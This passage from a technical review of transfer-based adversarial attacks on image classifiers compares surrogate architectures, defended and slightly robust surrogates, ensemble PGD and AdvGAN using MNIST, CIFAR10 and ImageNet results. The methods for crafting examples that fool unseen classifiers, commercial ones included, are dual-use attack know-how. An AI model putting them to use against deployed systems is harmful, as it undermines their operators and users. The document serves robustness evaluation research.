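| Linear, λ = 10⁻² | 0.10 | 87.1% | – | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | – | 48.1% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Sigmoid, 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | – | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Sigmoid, 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14.0% | 23.8% | 20.3% | – | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | – |
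| None (random noise) | 0.30 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| None (clean digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Almost every error rate under attack is close to a multiple of 1/256, so these rates were probably measured on only 256 digits. The margin of error would then be about ±6 points for rates near 50% and ±3 points for rates near 7%.

The linear model with λ = 1 was the best surrogate against the sigmoid networks, although it was the worst classifier, with errors on a fifth of clean digits. Its examples fooled both networks almost half the time. Its changes to the digits were also the largest, more than twice the size of the changes in examples made on the sigmoid networks themselves. Size can't be the whole reason its examples transferred, because random noise twice as large as the linear model's changes caused errors on only about 5% of digits. The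 autoencoder's examples also transferred poorly to the sigmoid networks, even though its changes were larger than those in the networks' own examples.

Transfer was often much stronger in one direction than in the other. The fairest comparison is between the linear model with λ = 10⁻⁴ and the two sigmoid networks, because fooling them took changes of similar size. The linear model's examples fooled the sigmoid networks on 2.0% and 3.9% of digits. The sigmoid networks' examples raised the linear model's error rate from 6.7% on clean digits to 28.9% and 38.2%.

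Because the search stops as soon as an image crosses the surrogate's boundary, some of these asymmetries may not carry over to larger attacks. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with split training data, for example, the asymmetry between two networks with different layer sizes almost disappeared when they enlarged the changes to d = 0.1. The autoencoder's apparent resistance may have a similar cause. It needed larger changes than the other two accurate models, so changes that barely fooled those models would often be too small to fool it.

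### Four architectures under one budget

Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same attack on every surrogate, FGSM at ε = 0.3. They used four architectures, each ending in a ten-output softmax layer.

| Architecture | Main layers |
|---|---|
| A | Two convolutional layers with 64 filters of 5×5 pixels each, then a fully connected layer of 128 units |
| B | Input dropout, then convolutional layers with 64 filters of 8×8, 128 of 6×6 and 128 of 5×5 |
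| C | Convolutional layers with 128 and 64 filters of 3×3, each followed by pooling, then a fully connected layer of 128 units |
| D | Four fully connected layers of 300 units and no convolution |

Input dropout sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero at each training step. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. A, B and D also use dropout in later layers. Tramèr and colleagues added a fifth network, B*, which is B without input dropout. Mądry and colleagues borrowed architecture B as a surrogate for their PGD-trained target.

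The table below gives the error rates of the undefended targets, with undefended surrogates.

| Target | White-box | From A | From B | From B* | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7% | – | 61.5% | 53.2% | 46.8% | 41.5% |
| B | 85.0% | 45.7% | – | 69.9% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| B* | 75.7% | 44.3% | 72.8% | – | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| C | 81.8% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 49.5% | – | 59.4% |
| D | 92.4% | 61.3% | 74.1% | 68.9% | 65.1% | – |

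An evaluator would report 54.3% accuracy for B under attack with A as the surrogate, but 14.1% with D. The gap between the strongest and weakest surrogates was smallest when D was the target, at 12.8 points, which is still many times the sampling error on 10,000 digits.

The choice of surrogate can also change which of two targets looks more robust. C made fewer errors than A on examples from B (55.8% against 61.5%) and on examples from B*. On examples from D, A made fewer errors than C (41.5% against 59.4%). A also made fewer errors under white-box FGSM. A researcher who used only B as the surrogate would therefore rank A and C in the opposite order from the white-box test.

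Using all four surrogates and keeping the highest error rate helps more for some targets than for others. For A, B and B*, the strongest transfer attack came within about three points of white-box FGSM or slightly exceeded it. It fell 22 points short for C and 18 points short for D. An evaluator with only the transfer results could not have known that C and D were the targets whose weakness the surrogates had missed.

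Each error rate comes from a single pair of networks, so the random seed may explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the five or six points between A and C when B is the surrogate.

### Why transfer is not symmetric

Examples from A fooled D on 61.3% of digits, while examples from D fooled A on only 41.5%. A difference in gradient size could explain this gap. The cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same in both directions, so under the straight-line approximation, the network with the larger gradient should be easier to fool.

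Dividing each transfer error by the target's white-box error roughly removes the difference in sensitivity. If sensitivity were the only cause of asymmetry, the resulting shares should match in both directions. The shares below are calculated from the previous table.

| Pair | Share of white-box error | Share in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | A to D: 66% | D to A: 64% |
| B and C | B to C: 68% | C to B: 70% |
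| C and D | C to D: 70% | D to C: 73% |
| B and D | B to D: 80% | D to B: 101% |
| A and C | A to C: 49% | C to A: 72% |
| A and B | A to B: 54% | B to A: 95% |

The two directions nearly match for three of the six pairs, including the pair A and D. In those three pairs, the asymmetry seems to come mostly from how fragile each target is. In two of the other pairs, A was a much weaker surrogate than its partner, which target fragility doesn't explain.

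A may be a weak surrogate because FGSM works poorly on it. Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM reached 17% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached on A, compared with 23% to 25% on B, B* and C, and 49% on D. A's loss is therefore the least linear of the five, so a single gradient step falls furthest short of the stronger attack. PGD examples from A might transfer better, but they might also overfit to A.

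### Capacity and smoothness

A's poor results fit the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer a simple surrogate. An attack on a network with an irregular loss surface is more likely to end on a peak that other networks don't share.

Architecture D, whose loss was closest to linear, supports this only in part. It was the strongest surrogate against B and C but the weakest against A. Szegedy and colleagues' linear model with λ = 10⁻⁴ is a clearer counterexample. Its scores are as smooth as possible, yet its adversarial examples barely affected the sigmoid networks. The linear models with more weight decay did much better, at least partly because their examples changed the images more. Smoothness seems to help when the surrogate has also learned patterns that matter to the target.

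Regularization may matter as much as the number and type of layers. B was a stronger surrogate than B* against all three targets they shared, by 8.3 points on A, 6.3 on C and 5.2 on D. Input dropout stops a network from relying on a few pixels, so it may spread the gradient over patterns that other networks also use. That explanation is untested, and with only one network of each kind, the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

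Outside MNIST, larger networks also tend to be worse surrogates. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* tested 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, a library of ready-made image models, under 14 versions of common attacks. AlexNet, an old and simple design, was the best surrogate for eight of the 14. RegNet_X_32GF, one of the most complex networks, was the worst surrogate for eight and the easiest target for all 14. VGG11 was an exception, a fairly small network that was the worst surrogate for targeted FGSM and PGD.

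Some of that study's success rates are hard to believe. Attacks succeeded on about 87% of images against the network used to make them, but most averaged 92% to 94% when transferred. These include the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which look for small changes and should therefore transfer less well, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST. The rates for untargeted FGSM and PGD, 64% and 46%, are more plausible.

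### Other kinds of classifier

The surrogate and the target need not both be neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a digit the label of the most similar training image.

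FGSM works directly on the network and on logistic regression. The other three needed different methods.

1. The SVM has a weight vector w_k for each digit k, which separates that digit from the other nine. For an image of digit k, the attack subtracts ε w_k/‖w_k‖, moving the image straight toward the boundary.
2. The nearest-neighbor classifier has no useful gradient because its prediction jumps from one training image to another. Papernot and colleagues let every training image z vote with a weight proportional to e^(−‖z − x‖²), which gives a smooth function, and applied FGSM to that.
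3. The decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. The attack finds a nearby leaf with a different label and changes only the pixels that decide the path to it.

"Transferability in Machine Learning" (Papernot et al., 2016) first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Models of the same kind differed only in their training images and seed. At ε = 0.3, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Transfer between two SVMs, two trees or two nearest-neighbor classifiers was weaker.

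The experiments on transfer between different kinds of model used one model of each kind, trained on 50,000 digits, and set ε to 0.25 for FGSM. The SVM attack was tuned so that its changes had the same average size as FGSM's, about 11.5% when measured by adding up the absolute pixel changes. The tree attack had no such setting, and its changes averaged only 1.05%.

Logistic regression was a strong surrogate. Adversarial examples crafted on it fooled the SVM on 91.43% of digits, the decision tree on 87.42%, and a majority vote of all five models on 44.14%. The vote gives limited protection because an attacker needs to fool only enough members to change the result.

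The decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29%. The convolutional network was the hardest, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. These ranges include examples made on the target itself, so FGSM fooled the convolutional network on at most 38.27% of digits even with full access to its weights. The network is also at a disadvantage as a surrogate, because most of the examples made on it failed to fool even the network itself. Logistic regression's examples fooled every other kind of target more often than the network's did, but some of that difference may come from FGSM suiting a linear model better.

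The tree's examples are not comparable with the others either, because their changes were about a tenth of the size. Their low transfer rates therefore don't show whether a tree would be a poor surrogate with changes of equal size. Under the ℓ∞ limit used elsewhere on MNIST, a fair test would let the tree attack change every pixel by up to ε.

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's outputs also has to choose a model that can imitate the target. Starting from 100 digits, Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates on the labels that each kind of target assigned. The table gives the share of test digits that the surrogate and target labeled the same way.

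| Surrogate | Network target | Logistic regression target | SVM target | Decision tree target | Nearest-neighbor target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78% | 82% | 80% | 63% | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 72% | 72% | 38% | 71% |

Neural network surrogates imitated every kind of target better. SVM surrogates matched another SVM on 80% of digits but matched the neural network and logistic regression targets on only 12%, little better than guessing. An attacker who knows nothing about the target therefore has good reason to start with a neural network. But the surrogate that best matches a target on clean digits may not produce the best attacks. With 800 queries, attacks from logistic regression surrogates fooled both the Amazon and Google classifiers more often than attacks from neural networks.

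### Is a matching architecture the worst case?

Attacks built on architecture B were slightly more effective against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST target than attacks built on a separately trained copy of it, which they had expected to be the most dangerous surrogate. The gap was 0.3 points, and because they tested one copy and one version of B, retraining could easily reverse it.

Tramèr and colleagues reported that adversarially trained targets were more vulnerable to attacks from surrogates with a different architecture than from surrogates with their own. They cited single-step attacks on ImageNet, where the differences were small. Attacks from an undefended Inception v4 made an adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassify 36.3% of images, compared with 35.6% for an undefended Inception v3. Inception ResNet v2 did slightly worse than the matching architecture, at 35.2%. Against an adversarially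 trained Inception ResNet v2, the error rates were 31.0% from Inception v4 and 30.6% from the matching architecture.

On MNIST, the strongest surrogate for four of the five adversarially trained targets had a different architecture from the target. These results don't directly contradict Mądry and colleagues, because the surrogates with a matching architecture had no defence, whereas a full copy of the target would also match its training procedure.

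For undefended targets, B and B* provide the closest test in Tramèr and colleagues' results of whether surrogates with the target's architecture transfer best, since they differ only in input dropout and the training run. B was the strongest surrogate against B*, as that belief predicts. Against B, however, the fully connected network D produced an error rate 16 points higher than B* did. The results don't include a second copy of B, which might have done better than either.

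A surrogate with a different architecture could improve more on a copy of the target when the target is PGD-trained, because a smaller share of the white-box accuracy loss transfers between PGD-trained copies than between naturally trained ones. A copy is a sensible first surrogate for both kinds of target, but the accuracy measured with it may not be the lowest that any surrogate could produce.

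### Choosing surrogates by similarity

If architecture is an unreliable guide, a measure of how networks process images might be a better one. A common choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts by giving two networks the same n images. For one layer of each network, it builds an n × n table of how similar that layer's responses are for every pair of images. After centering the tables, K and L, so that their rows and columns average zero, the score is

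CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is close to 1 if the same pairs of images are similar in both layers, and close to 0 if the similarities in one layer are unrelated to those in the other. The layers can differ in size because both tables are n × n. Averaging the scores over pairs of layers gives one score for the two networks.

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* tested whether this score predicts transfer between its 20 networks. The scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45. Comparing only layers at similar depths spread the scores out more but did not predict transfer any better.

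The researchers trained a decision tree to predict each transfer rate from the similarity score and the two networks' layer counts, then tested it on a fifth of the data. For untargeted FGSM, the tree's squared error was more than twice that of always guessing the average. Its error was 19% higher than this baseline for untargeted FGSM and PGD together, but 69% lower for targeted FGSM.

The tree did best on the Carlini-Wagner attacks and on attacks that use only a model's outputs, reducing the squared error by 94% to 99%. These attacks also had the implausibly high transfer rates, which varied little between networks. The layer counts may explain much of the tree's success, because they can identify the target network. The tree could then learn that target's usual error rate without using similarity. Testing it on networks absent from the training data, with and without the similarity score,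 would show whether its success comes from similarity or from identifying the target.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using both surrogates that are similar to the target and surrogates that are dissimilar to it. They reason that similar surrogates are likely to share many adversarial directions with the target and with one another, so adding more of them reveals few new ones. Attacks from dissimilar surrogates may transfer less well on average but could expose different weaknesses. Their procedure uses more than two surrogates, preferably at least five, with at least one from each group. They suggest a CKA score of about 0.55 or more for the similar group and about 0.35 or less for the dissimilar one.

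They report no experiment, so it is unknown whether choosing surrogates this way finds more errors than choosing the same number at random. The thresholds come from the 20 torchvision networks and are near the ends of the range of scores for pairs of those networks. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 0.05, only about four or five of the 190 pairs would qualify for each group. Small MNIST networks may have a different range.

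The MNIST results give the idea some indirect support. Attacks from B*, B's closest relative, failed to expose much of the weakness in B that attacks from the very different D revealed. B*, however, was most vulnerable to attacks from its own closest relative. Using both similar and dissimilar surrogates would have exposed both weaknesses. Testing the idea directly on MNIST would take little compute. Researchers could train several networks of each architecture, choose surrogates by CKA in some trials and at random in others, and compare how close the error rate from each set of surrogates comes to the white-box error rate.

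## Surrogates trained with the target's defence

A surrogate can share the target's architecture and training images but lack its defence. In a public MNIST contest in 2017, PGD examples made on an undefended network lowered a PGD-trained target's accuracy more than examples made on a network with the same defence. On CIFAR10, by contrast, examples from an undefended surrogate had almost no effect on such a target, while those from a defended one reduced its accuracy by about a quarter.

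### The MNIST challenge

Madry's group opened the contest in June 2017. The target was a PGD-trained network with public code and architecture but a secret random seed and secret weights. The group also published a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

Attackers could download the weights of two other networks to use as surrogates, one naturally trained and one with the target's defence. Mądry and colleagues report that the defended surrogate differed from the secret target network only in its random starting weights.

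Each entrant submitted a modified copy of all 10,000 test digits, made at ε = 0.3. The group ran the secret network on these images and sent back the network's accuracy and its prediction for every digit. Anyone who entered twice could have learned from the first reply, so the contest wasn't quite a pure transfer test.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | Public network with the target's defence | 97.79% |
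| FGSM, cross-entropy | Public network with the target's defence | 97.66% |
| Gaussian filter on selected pixels | Public network with the target's defence | 97.33% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | Public naturally trained network | 96.81% |
| FGSM, margin loss | Public naturally trained network | 96.08% |
| FGSM, margin loss | Architecture B | 94.36% |
| PGD | Three adversarially trained copies together | 93.54% |
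| AdvGAN | Not stated | 92.76% |

After the contest closed in October 2017, the group released the secret weights and started a leaderboard for white-box attacks. PGD with 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy to 92.52% with one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The record is 88.00%, set by Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack in August 2021, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 88.00%. An evaluator using only PGD examples transferred from the defended public network would have counted 221 errors, fewer than a fifth of the 1,200 that the record attack caused.

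The two single-surrogate PGD entries used the same loss, so they can be compared directly. The undefended surrogate caused 98 more errors than the defended one. The undefended surrogate also caused more errors with FGSM, but those two entries used different losses. The result for architecture B can't be included in this comparison because the leaderboard doesn't show whether that surrogate had a defence.

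### Attacking several surrogates together

Florian Tramèr submitted the attack on three copies. It used PGD on networks with the target's architecture and defence, as the weakest entry in the table did, but it left the target's accuracy 4.25 points lower than that entry. PGD can attack several surrogates at once with a small change to how it computes each step. It takes every surrogate's gradient at the current image, averages the gradients pixel by pixel and follows the sign of the average.

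The table shows one step on three pixels, with invented gradients.

| Pixel | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Step using copy 1 alone | Step using all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | up | up |
| Second | +2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | up | down |
| Third | −6 | +1 | +2 | −1 | down | down |

At the second pixel, the other two copies outweigh the first. At the third, one copy with a large gradient outweighs two whose gradients point the other way. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe the benefit of combining different architectures as a more general attack direction.

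An attacker can change this weighting by averaging the surrogates' probabilities instead of their losses. If surrogate k gives the true class probability pₖ and has cross-entropy loss Lₖ, the gradient of the combined loss is

∇[−log((1/K) Σₖ pₖ)] = Σₖ wₖ ∇Lₖ, where wₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ.

If the surrogates give the correct class probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the first surrogate's gradient gets 90% of the weight, so the attack concentrates on the surrogate it has not yet fooled. Averaging the losses instead gives each gradient a third of the weight. The leaderboard doesn't show which version Tramèr used.

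Using three surrogates can't fully explain the drop in accuracy from 97.79% to 93.54%. In the simple model of retrained copies described earlier, three surrogates improve the alignment with the target's gradient by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, but the number of errors nearly tripled, from 221 to 646. Errors can grow faster than the loss if many digits lie just short of the decision boundary, but Tramèr's copies may also have been better surrogates individually, or the attack may have used more steps. Results for each copy on its own would separate these causes.

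### AdvGAN

The winning entry came from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. FGSM and PGD compute gradients separately for every image they attack. AdvGAN instead trains a network, the generator G, to turn any digit x into a perturbation G(x). The attacker trains it by minimizing

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge.

L_adv is small when the surrogate assigns x + G(x) to the attacker's chosen wrong class. L_GAN comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell changed digits from real ones, so the generator has to make its changes look natural. L_hinge penalizes perturbations whose ℓ2 length exceeds a chosen bound. The constants α and β balance the three terms.

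When Xiao and colleagues removed the discriminator's term, the attack's success on MNIST fell from 98.3% to 91.1%. Once trained, the generator needs no access to the surrogate. It made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM.

They also describe a version for attackers who can query the target. The attacker first trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs on ordinary digits. In the static version, the surrogate then stays fixed while the generator trains. In the dynamic version, the attacker alternates between improving the generator and retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. The table gives success rates against three undefended MNIST networks, using a surrogate with architecture C, which comes from Carlini and Wagner and is not the C in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

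| Target | Static surrogate | Dynamic surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| C | 87.3% | 94.0% |

The static surrogate worked much better when its architecture matched the target's. With the target's answers to adversarial images, the surrogate's architecture hardly mattered.

The contest didn't offer this kind of access beyond one emailed reply per entry, and the paper doesn't identify the surrogate that produced the 92.76%. The public defended network is a plausible candidate. A generator trained directly on it lowered its accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD lowered it to 93.66%. If the same generator made the contest entry, then the surrogate that looked weakest under PGD also produced the best transfer attack, and its poor results under PGD were due more to PGD than to the defence.

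A generator might transfer better because it uses the same weights for every digit, which makes it harder for it to exploit details of the surrogate's loss around a single image. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, found that a generator transferred better than PGD between undefended CIFAR10 networks. PGD was stronger on the surrogate itself, reducing accuracy to 1.32%, compared with 6.08% for their best generator. On a retrained copy, the generator reduced accuracy to 14.74% and PGD reduced it to 22.88%.

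The generator could not make up for an unsuitable surrogate, though. Against a PGD-trained network, its examples lowered accuracy only from 75.71% to 75.52%.

### Matching the defence on CIFAR10

Mądry and colleagues tested every combination of two network sizes and three training methods on CIFAR10. The table gives the accuracy of each target against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The surrogate always comes from a separate training run, even when its size and training method match the target's.

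| Target | Clean | Small, natural surrogate | Small, FGSM-trained | Small, PGD-trained | Wide, natural surrogate | Wide, FGSM-trained | Wide, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, natural | 92.7% | 6.6% | 71.6% | 71.8% | 1.4% | 51.4% | 75.6% |
| Small, FGSM-trained | 87.4% | 66.3% | 40.3% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 26.8% | 66.2% |
| Small, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 57.7% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 65.2% |
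| Wide, natural | 95.2% | 10.9% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 90.3% | 67.6% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 86.4% | 86.8% | 72.1% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

The wide PGD-trained network kept 86.0% accuracy against attacks from a naturally trained surrogate with the same architecture, 1.3 points below its clean accuracy. Attacks from a PGD-trained surrogate with the same architecture lowered its accuracy to 64.2%. The small PGD-trained surrogate lowered it to 72.1%, which was still a far larger drop than any undefended surrogate of either size caused. An evaluator who matched the target's architecture but not its defence would have concluded that the network was almost immune to transfer attacks.

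For all six targets, the strongest PGD attack came from a surrogate trained by the same method. But the strongest FGSM attacks on the two FGSM-trained targets came from surrogates trained by another method.

PGD training made the targets more vulnerable to examples from PGD-trained surrogates. Examples from the wide PGD-trained surrogate lowered the wide natural target's accuracy by 15.5 points and the wide PGD-trained target's by 23.1. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD training improved the target's resistance to every kind of surrogate except PGD-trained ones.

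### The same test on MNIST

Wang and Yu ran a similar comparison on MNIST with one architecture and three training methods: natural training, PGD training and their own defence, adversarial network training. In their defence, a generator learns perturbations that raise a classifier's loss, while the classifier is trained at the same time to resist them. The table shows accuracy against ten-step PGD at ε = 0.3.

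| Target | Clean | White-box | Natural surrogate | PGD-trained surrogate | Adversarial network surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 99.40% | 0.00% | 3.41% | 86.10% | 91.36% |
| PGD-trained | 98.70% | 92.92% | 96.18% | 95.01% | 96.48% |
| Adversarial network | 99.32% | 87.09% | 96.19% | 95.24% | 95.78% |

Here the PGD-trained surrogate was 1.2 points stronger than the natural one against the PGD-trained target, the reverse of the contest result.

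Wang and Yu concluded that, across their datasets, the best surrogate was usually one trained by the same method as the target but from a different seed. In the last row of the table, however, the PGD-trained surrogate beat the same-method surrogate by half a point. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the PGD-trained surrogate was the strongest against all three kinds of target. It reduced the accuracy of their adversarial network classifier to 57.52%, while the same-method surrogate reduced it to only 81.68%.

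### Why one defended surrogate looked weak

The contest and CIFAR10 results are easier to compare by the share of the accuracy loss from white-box PGD that transfers, calculated as for the retrained copies. The contest row uses the white-box result for 100 steps and a single start. It assumes that the secret network's clean accuracy was 98.8%, like that of the main MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' paper.

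| PGD-trained target | Share of white-box loss, natural surrogate | Share of white-box loss, PGD-trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, contest | 32% | 16% |
| MNIST, Wang and Yu | 44% | 64% |
| CIFAR10, small, Mądry and colleagues | 4% | 67% |
| CIFAR10, wide, Mądry and colleagues | 3% | 62% |
| CIFAR10, Wang and Yu | 3% | 57% |

The contest's defended surrogate was unusually weak. The retrained copy in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments transferred 50% of the white-box loss, so defended surrogates don't seem to be weak on MNIST in general. Natural surrogates did consistently better on MNIST than on CIFAR10.

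Natural surrogates may succeed because the perturbation budget is about ten times larger on MNIST than on CIFAR10. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that an attack with a large budget may cause errors by damaging the image in a way that would confuse many classifiers, even if the surrogate and target share no particular weakness. This could explain some of the errors from natural MNIST surrogates, and a comparison with random noise of the same size would help test it.

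The weakness of the defended surrogate is harder to explain. Mądry and colleagues inspected the contest's public and secret networks and found that each used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Every working filter had a single nonzero weight, so it passed on only the pixels above some brightness threshold. If an attacker can't raise a pixel above the lowest threshold, changing that pixel has no effect on the network, and the gradient for that pixel is zero throughout the attack.

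This could make the attack miss useful changes if the two networks had different thresholds. Suppose the lowest threshold is 0.45 in the surrogate and 0.35 in the target. A pixel that starts at 0.1 can reach 0.4, which is enough to affect the target but not the surrogate. PGD on the surrogate would get no gradient signal to brighten that pixel, while an undefended surrogate would probably have a nonzero gradient there.

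Mądry and colleagues don't offer this explanation for the contest result, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so few would fall between the thresholds. The two networks also had similar patterns of class biases, the fixed amounts that a network adds to each digit's score, which suggests they had learned much the same defence. With only one public surrogate of each kind, an unlucky seed or poor PGD settings are at least as likely to explain the result. The contest is therefore weak evidence that an attacker should avoid surrogates with the target's defence.

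### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarially training the surrogate can also help attacks on a target with no defence, provided the surrogate gets only a little of this training. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested ResNet50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different ℓ2 lengths. They ran a 300-step targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, and counted a success only when the target assigned the image to the chosen wrong class.

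The table gives success rates for three undefended targets. ViT is an image transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with text.

| Perturbation length in the surrogate's training | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of length 0.1 is tiny compared with the attack's own changes, which could reach a length of about 24 on a 224 by 224 color image. Yet adversarially training the surrogate with perturbations this small nearly doubled the success rate against VGG16, and 0.1 was about the best length for every convolutional target. Somewhat larger perturbations worked best against transformers.

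Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features the networks use. A strongly defended surrogate does not use many of the fragile patterns that undefended targets rely on, so its adversarial examples don't alter those patterns. To test this, they changed images until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to a different photograph, then checked whether the target also responded similarly to the two images. For VGG16, the cosine similarity was 0.33 with an undefended surrogate, 0.53 at a training length of 0.1 and 0.33 at a length of 5.

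Against adversarially trained targets there was no such early peak. Success rose as the surrogate became more robust, in line with the CIFAR10 results.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of slight robustness to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training minimizes the ordinary loss plus the extra loss that the worst permitted perturbation causes. Near an image where the loss is at a minimum, that extra loss is approximately

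½ σ ε²,

where σ is the loss's greatest curvature and ε is the ℓ2 budget used in training. Training therefore flattens the loss, which makes the surrogate's gradient more stable as the attack moves the image. In their measurements, most of the smoothing came at small budgets. The surrogate's gradients kept becoming less similar to those of undefended targets as the budget grew, so beyond some point more adversarial training made transfer worse.

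A heavily defended network can be very smooth and still point the attack in the wrong direction, which qualifies Demontis and colleagues' advice to use smooth surrogates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues got better results by combining two other training methods. One penalizes the network's sensitivity to changes in its input, and the other favours weights for which the loss stays low when they are changed slightly. On CIFAR10, PGD at 8/255 succeeded against VGG16 71.4% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 82.7% with an adversarially trained one and 96.6% with one trained by the combined methods, averaged over three seeds.

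### Large comparisons of defended surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) trained the 36 architectures on ImageNet with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute because it uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. It compared these networks with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The main test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with and without the defence, and attacked 2,000 photographs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

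| Surrogate | Defended targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Defended surrogates produced stronger attacks against both kinds of target. This seems to contradict Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 results, in which attacks from PGD-trained surrogates transferred poorly to undefended networks.

The difference may come from how robust the surrogates were. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked their networks at the same budget, 8/255. "Defense That Attacks" trained its networks at 2/255 but attacked at 16/255. White-box PGD at only 5/255 left every defended network with less than 13% accuracy. These surrogates were therefore only slightly robust relative to the attack, like the ones Springer and colleagues had found to work well against undefended targets.

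The attack may not work well on MNIST. It averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and multiplies the result by each pixel's brightness. A black pixel always gets a value of zero, so the attack would never brighten a digit's black background.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used a much smaller budget, 4/255, and counted only photographs that every network had classified correctly before the attack. Against a defended ResNet-50, PGD examples from an undefended ResNet-50 succeeded 0.4% of the time. Examples from three networks with the same defence but other architectures succeeded 6.8% to 7.4% of the time, which is more often but still less than a quarter of the 32.2% success rate of a white-box attack.

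Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) made the largest comparison, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, with nine attacks and 181 models trained on CIFAR10 or ImageNet. They ranked the defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and used the least robust, the median and the most robust as surrogates. The table gives error rates on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over all nine attacks.

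| Surrogate | 12 undefended targets | 66 defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| Undefended | 77.41% | 14.82% |
| Defended, least robust | 20.70% | 19.43% |
| Defended, median | 26.83% | 21.28% |
| Defended, most robust | 28.21% | 20.55% |

Undefended surrogates were far better against undefended targets, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. Against defended targets, undefended surrogates added 2.5 points to the error rate, while the median defended surrogate added 9.0. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the corresponding increases were 1.7 and 4.2 points.

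One attack, Large Geometric Vicinity, did well against undefended targets even with defended surrogates. It trains the surrogate further without the defence, which may remove much of the surrogate's robustness.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates are better for transfer attacks. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR10 models by robustness, split the ranking into ten groups and picked one model at random from each. They used these ten surrogates to attack all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the error rate was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that the two were unrelated.

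Ten surrogates are too few to support a conclusion that strong. Even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.63. The surrogates also differed in architecture and training method, which could hide an effect of robustness. Springer and colleagues found that success against defended targets rises with the surrogate's robustness, but they used a single architecture and varied only the strength of the defence, including an undefended version. Their finding is therefore compatible with this one.

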